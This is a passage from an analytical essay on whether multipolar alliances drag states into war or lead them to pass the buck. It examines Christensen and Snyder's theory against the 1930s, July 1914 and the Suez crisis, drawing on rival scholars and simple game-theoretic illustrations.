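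Stalin expected France and Britain to hold out for a long time. In March 1939 he said publicly that the democracies were economically and militarily stronger than Germany, and that the Soviet Union would not pull other countries' chestnuts out of the fire. One of his generals, D. G. Pavlov, had returned from the Spanish Civil War and persuaded him that massed tanks could not break through a modern defence. Khrushchev later recalled that when France fell in 1940, Stalin asked his colleagues whether the French couldn't "put up any resistance at all". Khrushchev succeeded Stalin and had denounced him before writing his memoir, but the surprise he describes fits what Stalin had said before the war.

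Stalin also seems to have tried to get others to fight first. During the Czechoslovak crisis of 1938, the Soviet Union promised to help Czechoslovakia if France did. Because France bordered Germany and the Soviet Union did not, French troops would have done most of the fighting. Christensen and Snyder think Stalin would probably have attacked at once, as Russia had in August 1914, if he had known that Germany could defeat France in about a month. That is hard to know, because his pact with Hitler in August 1939 also gave him eastern Poland and a free hand in much of the Baltic region, which was a reason to stay out of the war regardless of how effective he thought tanks would be.

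France is a more complicated case because it went to war in 1939 on worse terms than it had turned down a year earlier. In September 1938, Hitler would have needed most of his army to defeat Czechoslovakia, leaving eight German divisions in the west and giving France an advantage there of about seven to one. The Siegfried line, Germany's western fortifications, had 517 bunkers and was 5% complete. But at Munich, France and Britain let Germany take the Sudetenland, Czechoslovakia's border region. When France declared war over Poland a year later, the line had 11,283 bunkers and Germany had 35 divisions available in the west.

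Christensen and Snyder attribute the change to British policy. French leaders believed that they would lose a long war alone but could win a defensive one with full British help. In 1938 Britain offered no help in a war for Czechoslovakia. By the summer of 1939 it had guaranteed Poland and decided to enlarge its army. France's desire for British help, they argue, also explains why it did not extend the Maginot line, its chain of forts facing Germany, as far as the Channel. A complete line might have let Britain shelter behind it, whereas an open route through Belgium gave Britain a reason to send troops.

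British leaders made the opposite calculation. Under a policy they called limited liability, they planned to send a small force to the continent and decide later whether to send more. Chamberlain thought the French defences were so strong that Hitler might not attack them at all. Leslie Hore-Belisha, the war secretary, even proposed announcing that no British army would ever come, so that France would have to finish its defensive line itself. Others had doubts at the time. In early 1938, Robert Vansittart, a senior Foreign Office official, was sure it was wrong to assume that France could hold out without a British force.

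Britain and France each got little help from the other. By May 1940 Britain had only about ten divisions in France, compared with some ninety French ones. Christensen and Snyder count four British divisions for that month, but that was the number in the autumn of 1939.

The guarantee to Poland in 1939 is the hardest fact for Christensen and Snyder's theory, because Britain and France believed that defence had the advantage, yet took on a new commitment to a country that neither expected to save. Christensen and Snyder answer that both wanted time, and thought Germany would need months to conquer Poland and would lose men doing it. Britain also feared that Poland would make a deal with Germany if it had no guarantee. On this view, the guarantee was a way of leaving part of the fighting to Poland. The explanation is plausible, but it stretches the term "buck-passing" to cover both France's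 refusal to fight in 1938 and its decision to fight in 1939.

At Munich, Chamberlain overestimated what German bombers could do to British cities. He then shifted spending from bombers to fighters, and by mid-1939 he thought a German air attack would probably fail. Christensen and Snyder say that this allowed him to guarantee Poland with less fear of the consequences. So stronger air defence made Britain more willing to support an ally, which is the reverse of what their figure suggests. The effect depends on whose defences improve. A state has less need to help an ally that can defend itself, but it takes a smaller risk in helping if it can defend its own cities.

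### Other explanations for the 1930s

Christensen and Snyder reject several rival explanations, with varying success. One is that France and the Soviet Union distrusted each other's politics too much to form a working alliance. They reply that republican France had allied with tsarist Russia. Another is that Poland and the other new states of eastern Europe separated the Soviet Union from Germany. They reply that Stalin still did not fight after September 1939, when the two countries shared a border. This reply is weaker than it looks, because by then Stalin had made his pact with Hitler.

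A third explanation is that the horror of 1914–18 had made everyone unwilling to fight. This may be true of many voters, but it doesn't fit Stalin, who cared little about bloodshed, or France in 1939. A French government that wanted only to avoid casualties could have abandoned Poland and hoped that Hitler would turn on the Soviet Union. France instead chose to prepare for a long war with British help.

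Germany's greater strength might also explain why its opponents preferred to defend themselves. Christensen and Snyder reply that weakness leads to a defensive policy only when defence seems to offer some protection. A weak state that thinks attack is easy may strike first, by surprise, because it cannot hope to survive by waiting.

They also reject the idea that a state resists an aggressor when it expects to be the next victim and passes the buck when it expects another state to be. Russia, for example, tightened its alliance with France before 1914 even as its planners came to expect that Germany would attack France first.

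They did least to rule out the explanation that leaders in the 1930s blamed tight alliances for the war of 1914 and so avoided them. They found little evidence for it, but they add that it was not a major focus of their research. It predicts almost the same behaviour as their own theory, so only close study of what leaders said in private could distinguish the two.

### Whether a dependent state can restrain its ally

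Chain-ganging requires both a belief that attack is easy and a cautious partner that cannot stop the reckless one beforehand. Christensen and Snyder followed Waltz on the second point, although the reckless ally also needs its partner. The four-power example can show how much that need matters.

Suppose the ally in the four-power world wants a prize worth 10. It wins the prize if its partner joins the war. If it fights alone, it gains nothing and has probability *p* of falling, a loss of 100. When *p* is 0.9, its expected loss from fighting alone is 90, so it should start the war only if it is more than 90% sure of support. When *p* is 0.2, the expected loss is 20, and it needs to be only about 67% sure. In both cases, moderate doubt about its partner would hold it back.

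Creating the doubt is difficult. If *p* is 0.9, the ally can work out that its partner would lose 22.5 by standing aside and 10 by joining, so it may take any refusal for a bluff. If *p* is 0.2, the partner would lose only 5 by standing aside, so its refusal is believable. A superpower's refusal is believable in both cases, because it would lose only 4.1 and 0.9 respectively by standing aside. The claim that a dependent state cannot restrain its ally therefore has some force when everyone thinks attack is easy, but much less otherwise.

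Governments can also make a refusal more believable by fixing the terms of their support before a crisis. In the 1880s, Bismarck told Austria-Hungary that Germany would not fight for Austro-Hungarian ambitions in the Balkans, even though Germany needed Austria-Hungary as an ally. In February 1888, when war with Russia looked possible, he published the text of their alliance, which obliged Germany to help only if Russia attacked.

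Fang, Johnson and Leeds (2014), in *To Concede or to Resist?*, give more general evidence that dependence can produce restraint. They built a game-theoretic model with three players: a state that makes a demand, its target, and the target's ally. When the challenger decides how much to demand, it has to consider whether the ally will fight. The target has to consider what its ally wants. If the ally recommends a settlement and the target values the alliance highly, the target may give way to keep the alliance.

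Invented numbers can illustrate the second effect. Suppose the target would lose 8 by giving way, and resisting against its ally's advice would carry a 50% chance of losing the alliance. Leaving aside losses from the fighting itself, a target that values the alliance at 10 risks an expected loss of 5 by resisting, so it resists. A more dependent target, which values the alliance at 20, risks an expected loss of 10, so its ally can persuade it to give way.

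Fang, Johnson and Leeds then tested the model statistically and found support for it. They conclude that allies can both deter challengers and restrain their own partners. This finding weakens any general claim that alliances make their members reckless. It is a weaker answer to Waltz's worry about 1914, because the model concerns a state that receives a demand, and the ally that worried Waltz may be the one making it. The model also does not directly compare a world with two great powers to one with several.

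Restraint of this kind can also hurt the state that advises it. In September 1938, Britain and France told Czechoslovakia that it would have to fight alone if it refused to give up the Sudetenland. Czechoslovakia gave in, and France avoided a war that month. Within six months, Germany had occupied the Czech lands, and France had lost the 34 Czechoslovak divisions that might have fought on its side.

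A state can fail to restrain an ally even when it does not depend on that ally. Pressman (2008), in *Warring Friends*, studies attempts by one ally to hold another back, including six American attempts to restrain Israel between the Kennedy presidency and the Gulf War of 1991. Three succeeded, in 1973, 1977 and 1991. Pressman argues that being stronger does not automatically let a state restrain its ally, since its leaders may disagree among themselves or care more about some other goal, and the weaker ally may deceive them. Six attempts within one alliance cannot give a reliable rate of success, but they do show that restraint can fail for reasons that have little to do with needing the ally. A failure of restraint in a multipolar system is therefore not by itself evidence that dependence caused it.

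### The difficulty of measuring the balance

The theory is useful only if someone can tell in advance whether leaders think attack or defence has the advantage. Christensen and Snyder acknowledge in a note that Jack Levy pointed out in 1984 how hard the balance between attack and defence is to measure, for both scholars and governments. Few technologies help only attackers or only defenders. Railways can carry defenders to a threatened frontier, but they can also let a centrally placed attacker defeat one enemy and then turn on another.

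Studying leaders' beliefs about the balance instead of the real balance avoids part of this problem, since historians can read what leaders wrote. But leaders may adjust what they say to suit a policy they have already chosen. In 1938 the French chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, told French politicians that an attack on the Siegfried line would be "a modernized Somme", after the 1916 battle in which both sides lost hundreds of thousands of men, but he told Chamberlain that a joint attack would surely succeed. He also expected Germany to break through Czechoslovakia's fortifications easily, though they were much more complete than Germany's own.

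Basil Liddell Hart, an influential British military writer, also seems to have first wanted Britain to avoid sending a large army to the continent, and only later come to believe that defence would be strong enough to make such an army unnecessary. If this was common, the wish to pass the buck produced the belief in strong defence, so the belief cannot explain the policy.

Christensen and Snyder admit that some of these judgements may have been rationalizations, but maintain that French leaders really believed, with reservations, that France and Britain together could hold Germany off. Stalin's surprise in 1940 is better evidence, because he had nothing to gain by feigning it after France had fallen. For a future case, the best evidence would be war plans, exercises and weapons orders from well before the crisis. These cost money to change, so they are less likely than speeches to reflect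 what was convenient for a government to say at the time.

### The peaceful 1880s and nuclear weapons

A multipolar system does not always produce either mistake. Europe had several great powers in the 1880s and no war among them. Christensen and Snyder suggest that Germany attacked nobody in the late 1880s because each possible opponent looked too strong to conquer, even if it fought alone. They allow that Bismarck's limited aims and diplomatic skill may also have mattered.

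The 1880s case falls in the same box of their figure as the 1930s, with several powers and a general belief that defence was strong. In their account, the outcomes differed because the potential attacker in the 1880s shared this belief, while Hitler had less faith in defence than the states that wanted to keep the peace. Those states felt safe in waiting, and he felt able to attack. The figure can therefore help predict how states will treat their allies, but predicting war also requires knowing what the potential attacker believes.

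Christensen and Snyder thought a future world of several nuclear powers might resemble the 1880s. If each can be sure of retaliating after an attack, none is likely to fall quickly, so none needs to rush to another's defence. In the four-power example, a *p* of 0.02 would put the loss from standing aside at 0.5, and even a war with small losses would not be worth joining. They made an exception for states with small nuclear arsenals that an enemy might destroy in a first strike. Such states might need protection from a larger nuclear power or from one another, and their allies would again have to decide whether to join at once or wait.

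## Whether allies dragged the great powers into war in July 1914

Waltz bases his account of allies who cannot restrain one another mainly on July 1914. Britain declared war 37 days after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, dates the start of the fighting to Austria-Hungary's bombardment of Belgrade on 29 July, after which Germany, Russia, France and Britain joined in a linked series of decisions. The last column of the table below shows which decisions writers have attributed to an alliance or a looser tie.

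| Date in 1914 | Decision | Tie given as the reason |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June | Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, kills the archduke in Sarajevo | None |
| 5–6 July | Germany promises Austria-Hungary its full support, the "blank cheque" | German alliance with Austria-Hungary |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia 48 hours to accept an ultimatum | None |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | None |
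| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilization | Russian support for Serbia, and confidence in France |
| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia, and France mobilizes | German alliance with Austria-Hungary, French alliance with Russia |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France | French alliance with Russia, which German planners took for granted |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany | British entente with France, and an 1839 treaty protecting Belgium |

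Several of these events do not fit well with the idea that allies dragged the great powers into war. Russia had no treaty that obliged it to defend Serbia. France never had to decide whether to attack Germany on Russia's behalf, because Germany attacked France first. Germany, supposedly dragged in by Austria-Hungary, was at war with Russia five days before Austria-Hungary was. Italy, an ally of Germany and Austria-Hungary, justified its neutrality by arguing that their treaty did not cover a war that Austria-Hungary had started.

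### The evidence for a chain gang

Waltz reasoned that the collapse of Austria-Hungary would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe, and that a German victory over France would have been a defeat for Russia too. Glenn Snyder similarly argued in *Alliance Politics* that the governments of 1914 considered losing an ally the worst outcome and war the second worst, and so did not dare to hold their allies back.

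Christensen and Snyder defend this reading in the most detail, starting with Germany's war plan. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German general staff until the end of 1905, wanted to defeat France within weeks and then turn on Russia, which would take longer to mobilize. He knew that firepower favoured troops in trenches, but he thought an attacker could go round them. An earlier chief, the elder Helmuth von Moltke, had planned a limited attack on Russia to help Austria-Hungary while the rest of the German army held a defensive line against France. If the French had not attacked that line, the war might have stayed in the east. Schlieffen expected the French to break through it, so under his plan even a war over the Balkans would begin with an attack on France.

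The plan also made Germany more dependent on Austria-Hungary, which would have to hold off much of the Russian army in the first weeks while most of the German army was in the west. Germany already wanted to keep Austria-Hungary out of Russian hands, and now it needed Austro-Hungarian troops as well. Christensen and Snyder argue that Germany therefore had to run risks to preserve Austria-Hungary's strength.

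German leaders also feared that Austria-Hungary would stop trusting them. In 1913, during the Balkan wars, Germany declined to back its ally in a confrontation, and Austria-Hungary gave way. Roads to the Great War (2023), a history blog, quotes the writer G. J. Meyer on the lesson Berlin drew, that "never again must Vienna have reason to doubt" the alliance. That fear helps explain Germany's promise in July 1914. But the 1913 episode also shows that Germany could restrain Austria-Hungary when it chose to, a year before the crisis in which it supposedly could not. The number of great powers did not change between 1913 and 1914, so it cannot by itself explain why Germany held its ally back the first time and encouraged it the second.

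French leaders changed their minds in a similar way. France gave Russia very little support in 1909, when Russia objected to Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia-Herzegovina. Russia gave France equally little in 1911, when France and Germany came close to war over Morocco. French leaders then concluded that a war with Germany was nearly inevitable and that fighting it alone would be worse than being pulled into a Balkan quarrel. Some officials even thought a war that began in the Balkans would be better, because Russia would be certain to fight in it.

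The new policy was first tested in November 1912, when Austria-Hungary mobilized part of its army to limit Serbia's gains after Serbia and its neighbours had defeated the Ottoman Empire. Raymond Poincaré, then the French prime minister and soon to be president, told the Russian ambassador that if Russia went to war, France would too. Alexandre Millerand, the war minister, complained to the Russian military attaché that Russia was responding too weakly, and said France was ready. Russia kept a year's conscripts in uniform beyond their term but otherwise held back, partly because a review had found its military stocks too low for a war.

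These exchanges show how much France feared losing Russia. If anything, the pressure ran from France to Russia, not from a reckless Russia to a cautious France. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought the Russians wanted Poincaré to refuse his support so that they could blame France for their own timidity. But Millerand's remark comes from the attaché's memoirs, published decades later, and the historian John Keiger has argued that Poincaré was not seeking war. Christensen and Snyder themselves say it would be an exaggeration to claim he was.

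Russia's planning changed too. In March 1910, a Russian attaché in Berlin told his French counterpart that Russia should not attack until its army had fully assembled, about two weeks after France began its offensive. The French officer replied that the two armies should strike when their combined effect would be greatest. He expected the armies near the Franco-German border to settle the campaign within twenty or thirty days of mobilization. From about 1911, Russian planners increasingly agreed with him because they feared that a beaten France would make a separate peace, leaving Germany free to turn its whole army against Russia.

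In August 1914, Russia invaded East Prussia before its army, or even the supply trains of the attacking units, had finished mobilizing. Germany moved two army corps from west to east, which may have helped the French slightly at the battle of the Marne. At Tannenberg, the Germans encircled and destroyed a Russian army of about 100,000 men. Historians have often blamed this disaster on French loans for Russian railways. Christensen and Snyder cite Soviet archival research that found no bargain trading loans for an early attack, and they attribute Russia's haste to fear that France would be defeated quickly.

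Russia's invasion of East Prussia is good evidence that Russian leaders thought France's survival essential to their own. It is weaker evidence of why Russia entered the war, because Germany had already declared war on Russia. Even if Russian leaders had not cared about France, Russia would still have been fighting Germany in August 1914, though it would probably have attacked later and with better supplies.

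Britain was less committed than the others, which Christensen and Snyder attribute to the Channel, the navy and the resources of the empire. It first sent about four divisions and hoped to finish the war as the least damaged power. As early as February 1912, David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, expected a German offensive in France to stall and thought that modest British help would keep the French fighting. Britain did not fully abandon this approach until 1916, when French reserves were running low and Russia seemed close to collapse. The British case therefore supports the link between feeling safe and making limited promises. Even so, Britain was at war three days after France mobilized, so its safety limited its initial contribution but did not keep it out of the war.

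### Tierney's hawks and doves

In *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, Dominic Tierney challenges both the logic of chain-ganging and its leading example. He describes an alliance between a hawk, which has a general interest in war, and a dove, which has a general interest in peace. Both also want to keep their partner from being defeated or changing sides. In these terms, chain-ganging means that a dove reluctantly follows a reckless hawk into war because it cannot let the hawk be defeated.

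Tierney drew on research about how allies restrain each other to question whether the dove is unable to hold the hawk back. The theory also applies only when one ally is a hawk and the other is a dove. Two hawks may go to war together without either dragging the other in, and two doves have no reason to start a war. Whether 1914 was a case of chain-ganging therefore depends on which governments were hawks.

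A 2011 student essay on E-IR, an international relations website, presents the case that Germany and Austria-Hungary were both hawks and attacked in concert, whereas allies within each bloc had usually restrained one another. The essay cites the historians Richard Hamilton and Holger Herwig, who concluded that Austria-Hungary's leaders were the first to choose war and did so deliberately. It also quotes *The Times* from April 1914, which expected the blocs to keep the peace because a power that wanted to fight would first have to convince its partners that its cause was just.

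The July record supports much of this. Germany gave its promise of support more than two weeks before the ultimatum and then urged Austria-Hungary to act quickly, which a reluctant partner would hardly have done. But German policy was less consistent when a wider war came close. In the early hours of 30 July, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg pressed Vienna to accept mediation. Later that day the chief of the general staff, the younger Helmuth von Moltke, urged Austria-Hungary to mobilize against Russia. Germany's leaders were too divided for the country as a whole to be called a hawk or a dove.

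France and Russia are harder to classify. France encouraged Russia in 1912, and Poincaré repeated his assurances on a visit to St Petersburg in July 1914. On 30 July, however, the French government ordered its troops to stay ten kilometres from the German border. Russia was the cautious partner in 1912 but in 1914 was the first great power to order general mobilization against another. It acted to support Serbia, which was too weak for its loss to change the European balance much. Russia's reasons included concern for its standing in the Balkans and memories of its humiliation in 1909. Neither is the kind of dependence Waltz had in mind.

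In *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914*, Christensen and Snyder limited their claim to the spread of wars. They also objected that Tierney had attributed to them a theory they did not hold, in which states become so tightly bound to their allies that they can no longer choose. They added that factors in their original work help assess Tierney's distinction between hawks and doves. Beliefs about attack and defence are an obvious example, since a government that expects a quick victory has less reason to behave like a dove.

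The reply fairly describes Christensen and Snyder's main argument, but their 1990 article also made a claim about how wars begin. They wrote that Germany's need to protect Austria-Hungary made war in eastern Europe more likely to break out. Waltz's account is even more open to the objection, because he used 1914 to show that cautious states have to follow adventurous ones.

Tierney's critique seriously weakens the claim that allies dragged peaceful great powers into war in July 1914, because Germany, the power that supposedly had to follow, backed the attack on Serbia from the start. It does much less to weaken the claim that alliances turned a war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia into a European one. The two claims are not fully separate, however, since Austria-Hungary sought a German promise before it acted and might not have attacked Serbia if it had expected to face Russia alone. So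 the alliance helped to start the war by emboldening Austria-Hungary, not by trapping an unwilling Germany.

### What German leaders wanted

Keir Lieber took the argument about German intentions further in a 2007 article, *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory*. He argued that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe, knew that it would probably be long and bloody, and did not act out of fear that their enemies would strike first. If he was right, Germany did not act on the beliefs that Christensen and Snyder use to explain the spread of the war, and its alliance with Austria-Hungary gave it an opportunity for war.

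Jack Snyder answered Lieber in a published exchange in 2008, defending the view that insecurity can lead states into war. In 1990, he and Christensen had accepted that Germany had aggressive aims but argued that it stumbled into a world war through misguided attempts to make itself safe. On this view, a state can deliberately choose war out of fear.

There is good evidence that Germany felt such fear. A contributor to Cambridge University Press' *Beginning the Great War* (2014) calls the growth of Russian military power the most fundamental change in the European system in the decade before 1914. Together with the Franco-Russian alliance, it made Germany feel less and less secure. This fits Copeland's theory of declining powers better than Waltz's theory of reckless allies. Germany would have had reason to fear Russia's growth even if Austria-Hungary had been perfectly cautious, although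 Russia's alliance with France made the danger worse.

In *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe*, Zagare offers a less sinister reading of German aims. Using a game-theoretic model of escalation, he concludes that general war came because Austria-Hungary and Germany both believed Russia would stand aside in the end. On this view, both took a deliberate risk, so the war was not an accident, but neither needed to want a war with every power in the opposing bloc.

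The belief had some basis in the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09. *Trading on Preconceptions* (Gartzke and Lupu 2012) recounts that Russia told Austria-Hungary it would not intervene even if Austro-Hungarian troops occupied Belgrade. Germany threatened war if Russia mobilized, and Russia backed down. Germany could reasonably conclude that firm support for its ally would work again. But it overlooked the effect of the humiliation on Russia, which had also lost credibility with Serbia and was unlikely to accept a second such defeat.

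Zagare's reading fits the split in German policy during the last days of July better than Lieber's. A government set on a European war would have had little reason to press Vienna to accept mediation once Russia began to prepare for war. Lieber's reading better fits Moltke, who had spoken before 1914 of fighting sooner rather than later. On either reading, German leaders chose to support Austria-Hungary and were not forced to by their ally.

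### Whether alliances produced the offensive plans

Christensen and Snyder treat faith in attack as the reason for tight alliances. Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, had argued in *1914 Revisited* (1986) that alliances also encouraged governments to adopt offensive plans, because a purely defensive army can do little to protect an ally on the far side of an enemy.

Russia had promised to help France, but if Germany put most of its army into an attack on France, Russian troops could not reach the front in France. The only quick way for Russia to relieve France was to attack Germany from the east. If Russia planned only to defend its own territory, Germany could leave a small force in East Prussia and use the rest of its army against France. The alliance would then be of little use to France in the weeks when France most needed it.

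The Franco-Russian staff talks of 1910 support Sagan. The Russian officers initially preferred to wait, but the French needed their help and pressed them to attack early. The needs of the alliance thus made Russia's plan more offensive. Christensen and Snyder can reply that France asked for an early attack only because it expected a decisive outcome within a month. If both governments had believed that France could hold out for two years, Russia could have completed its mobilization before keeping its promise.

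Germany is a weaker example for Sagan's argument. Protecting Austria-Hungary required an attack on Russia, but the elder Moltke's plan would have provided one. Schlieffen's plan instead sent most of the army west, against France, and left Austria-Hungary exposed during the first weeks. Schlieffen overestimated France's ability to attack, and this explains his choice better than loyalty to an ally does.

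How such a war could be prevented depends on whether faith in attack produces unconditional alliances or alliances produce offensive plans. In the first case, better knowledge of the strength of defence should loosen the alliances. In the second, that knowledge alone will not be enough, because a state with a distant ally will still need a way to attack the ally's enemy. In 1914 alliances and faith in attack seem to have reinforced each other. France wanted an early Russian offensive to save it from rapid defeat, and each side's offensive plans made a quick victory or defeat look more likely.

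### Trade and the transfer of decisions to weaker partners

Gartzke and Lupu use 1914 to examine whether trade prevents war. They divide Europe into a closely connected group, mainly Britain, France, Germany and Russia, and a loosely connected group in the east, including Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire and the Balkan states. Russia belonged to both. In 1913, the average pair of countries in the first group did $290 million of trade in 2008 dollars, compared with $17 million in the second. On average, a partner accounted for 10.3% of a country's trade in the first group and 5% in the second.

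The two groups handled crises differently between 1871 and 1913. Britain and France came close to war over Siam in 1893 and over rival claims in East Africa in 1898, but settled both disputes. Germany backed down over Morocco in 1905–06 and again in 1911. When Russian warships fired on British fishing boats in 1904, mistaking them for Japanese vessels, Britain did not retaliate. In the Balkans, by contrast, wars broke out in the 1870s, 1885 and 1897, and twice in 1912–13.

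Gartzke and Lupu argue that the crises of these years made the better connected powers more anxious to show loyalty to their partners, and that tighter commitments then gave more control over foreign policy to countries with little economic reason to avoid fighting, above all Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Bismarck had ruled out fighting over the Balkans, but by 1914 a Balkan dispute could commit Germany to war because Austria-Hungary had made it a test of the alliance.

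Economic data give this some support. Trade equaled only about 16% of Austria-Hungary's national output in 1913, compared with about 38% of Germany's. Austria-Hungary also lost much of its trade with Serbia after 1906, when it stopped importing Serbian livestock in a dispute known as the Pig War. Serbia found other buyers, so the two countries had less trade with each other to lose in a later war.

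But the trade figures are awkward for this argument. Of all the pairs for which Gartzke and Lupu give 1913 figures, Germany and Russia traded the most, and they were the first two great powers to go to war with each other. Russia did about 45% of its trade with Germany. Britain and Germany traded the second most, and were at war three days later. Gartzke and Lupu answer that alliances overrode the restraint that trade would otherwise have imposed. This may be true, but it makes the outbreak of war hard to use as evidence for or against their theory.

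The earlier crises also differed in what was at stake. Britain and France could divide colonial territory without threatening each other's survival, whereas Austria-Hungary's leaders thought Serbian nationalism could break up their state. Allies also mattered in Morocco. Gartzke and Lupu cite the historian L. C. F. Turner, who gave three reasons for Germany's retreat in 1911: its navy was too weak, French withdrawals of short-term loans had hurt the Berlin stock exchange, and neither Austria-Hungary nor Russia had much interest in Morocco. Their lack of interest made the dispute easier to contain, and Russia's left France worried about Russian support.

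Gartzke and Lupu acknowledge that they show a correlation in a few cases and do not trace how trade influenced individual decisions. Their most useful point about allies, which does not depend on trade, is that a great power that promises unconditional support lets its partner decide when that support will be needed, and the partner may have much less to lose from the resulting war.

### Britain's choice between deterrence and restraint

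British leaders tried to keep that control by relying on the vagueness of their ententes. In April 1912, Grey said that Britain could not bind itself to join France in every war with Germany, but would not promise Germany to stay out either. *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour 2006) examines this policy with a three-player game. The players are Challenger, Protégé and Defender, which in 1914 were roughly Germany, France (with Russia behind it) and Britain.

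The game has up to four moves:

1. The challenger makes a demand or accepts the status quo.
2. The protégé concedes or holds firm.
3. If the protégé holds firm, the defender supports it or does not.
4. A challenger facing a supported protégé backs down or fights. A protégé without support gives way, and then either stays with the defender or finds a new partner.

Zagare and Kilgour assign illustrative values to each outcome. For Britain, war is worth 1 and a German retreat 8. Deserting France is worth 2 if France remains a partner and 0 if it leaves. If Britain is certain that Germany will fight, supporting France is the better choice only if the chance that a deserted France would leave is above 50%. If Germany is as likely to back down as to fight, supporting France yields 4.5 on average. Deserting it yields at most 2, so Britain should support France even if it is sure of French loyalty.

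If Germany is what Zagare and Kilgour call a determined challenger, it values an immediate French concession at 10, the status quo at 4, war at 1 and a retreat at 0. If Germany knew that France would hold firm and that Britain would support it, a demand could bring Germany at most 1, so it would do better to keep the status quo. If British support is doubtful, France may concede, and Germany may think a demand worth the risk. If Germany makes the demand and Britain does support France, Germany fights, because it prefers war to backing down.

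They find that, in general, a firm commitment works only when the protégé's threat to leave is highly credible. Otherwise the defender does best with a "straddle", a policy that leaves its support uncertain. A straddle sometimes deters the challenger and restrains the protégé, but it always fails against a determined challenger. British policy in 1914 could therefore have been sensible given what Grey knew and still have failed.

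The result depends on Germany preferring the status quo to war. If Lieber is right and German leaders wanted a European war, a clear British promise would not have stopped them. Bethmann Hollweg's conduct suggests that he, at least, did not want one. On 29 July Grey warned the German ambassador that Britain might not stand aside, and when Bethmann Hollweg learned of this, he pressed Vienna to accept mediation. Austria-Hungary had already declared war on Serbia by then, so an earlier warning might have had more effect.

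The model does not directly cover the number of great powers, but that number probably affects how seriously a defender takes its protégé's threat to leave. In the Bosnian crisis, German leaders feared that Austria-Hungary might turn to Britain and France if Germany did not support it. A similar threat would have been much less believable in a two-power world, where Waltz thought followers had few alternatives. The presence of several great powers could therefore make restraint harder even if no ally's army were indispensable.

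### How the war spread

In *Contagion and War* (2018), John Vasquez, who had criticized the attempts to repair Waltz's theory, explains the war's growth as contagion. He argues that a war between two states draws in others through alliances, but also through shared borders, territorial rivalry, opportunity, brute force and economic dependence.

Alliances and ententes explain much of how the war spread in its first week. Belgium, however, had no alliance with either bloc and entered because German troops invaded it. Shared borders and old territorial disputes mattered too, especially between France and Germany, which had taken Alsace and part of Lorraine from France in 1871. Japan, which declared war on Germany later in August, was allied with Britain but also saw a chance to take German possessions in China and the Pacific. Italy changed sides in 1915 after Britain, France and Russia promised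 it territory.

Vasquez's approach helps show which cases chain-ganging can explain. The concept fits best where a state fought because it could not let an ally be defeated, as Russia did when it hurried into East Prussia. It is a poor explanation when an enemy gave the state no choice or the state joined for gain. Some entries in July and August 1914 had more than one cause, so counting alliance links between the belligerents will overstate how many of them an ally drew in.

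The accounts disagree most about Germany, as the following table shows. A dash marks a power that is not central to the account.

| Account | Germany | Russia | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and Snyder | Its plan turned an eastern war into a European one and increased its need for Austria-Hungary | Attacked early for fear that France would fall | Feared abandonment after 1911 and encouraged Russia | Felt safe enough to limit its commitment |
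| E-IR essay, on the same side as Tierney | Attacked in concert with Austria-Hungary | Joined as the war spread | Joined as the war spread | Joined as the war spread |
| Lieber | Chose war to dominate Europe | — | — | — |
| Sagan | Planned to attack partly because it had an ally to protect | Had to attack to be of use to France | Needed an early Russian attack | — |
| Gartzke and Lupu | Let Austria-Hungary decide when its support would be needed | Tied itself to Serbia | Restrained by trade in earlier crises, then bound by its alliance | Restrained by trade in earlier crises |
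| Zagare | Gambled that Russia would stand aside | Did not stand aside as expected | — | — |
| Zagare and Kilgour | Preferred fighting to backing down | Britain hoped to restrain it indirectly | Britain hoped to restrain it by staying vague | Kept its support uncertain, which could not deter a determined Germany |
| Vasquez's routes, applied to 1914 | Alliance with Austria-Hungary | Rivalry with Austria-Hungary over the Balkans | Alliance with Russia, and a disputed border with Germany | Entente with France, and the invasion of Belgium |

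## How the superpowers restrained allies and were still drawn into their wars

In July 1914 Germany urged Austria-Hungary on, but in the autumn of 1956 the United States made Britain and France, two of its closest allies, halt their war at Suez within nine days of the first attack. Suez best fits the claim that the superpowers in a two-power world can act alone, while Korea, Vietnam and the Taiwan Strait fit it much less well.

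### Suez, 1956

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal in July 1956. On 24 October British, French and Israeli officials met secretly at Sèvres, near Paris, and agreed that Israel would invade Egypt and that Britain and France would then send troops, supposedly to protect shipping. They did not tell the US government. Israel attacked on 29 October, and British and French paratroopers landed along the canal on 5 November.

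President Eisenhower had no intention of using force against his allies, so he turned to economic pressure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Suez Canal Crisis* explains that Britain was especially vulnerable to it. Investors were selling the pound, and Britain lost $279 million of its gold and dollar reserves in November alone. It needed help from the International Monetary Fund, where the United States had the most votes, and it needed American oil because ships sunk by Egypt had blocked the canal. George Humphrey, the Treasury secretary, told the British that they would get no American aid until they announced a withdrawal. After they did, the Fund gave them access to $1.3 billion in December. France was harder to pressure because it had arranged its own credit with the Fund in October, but it could not easily carry on without Britain.

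Washington could do this because neither ally could hurt it much in return. Britain and France had no other protector. According to Origins' *The Suez Crisis (1956)*, Soviet leaders were threatening to retaliate against London and Paris with weapons of mass destruction. The United States still meant to defend both countries against a Soviet attack, so it could oppose them in Egypt without giving up its position in Europe. Germany had no such choice once Austria-Hungary was at war with Serbia, because withholding help could have left its ally to face Russia alone.

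American pressure ended the invasion of Egypt but did not prevent it, because the allies expected Washington to object and hid their plan. American officials feared that supporting the invasion would turn Arab countries towards the Soviet Union, so the rivalry between the superpowers was itself a reason to restrain an ally. Afterwards, French leaders were less willing to rely on American protection, and France tested its own atomic bomb in 1960, but this did little to change the balance with the Soviet Union.

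Both superpowers bypassed their allies in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Khrushchev agreed to remove the Soviet missiles without consulting Fidel Castro, who was furious. Kennedy secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey and did not tell the Turkish government.

### Wars over places of little weight

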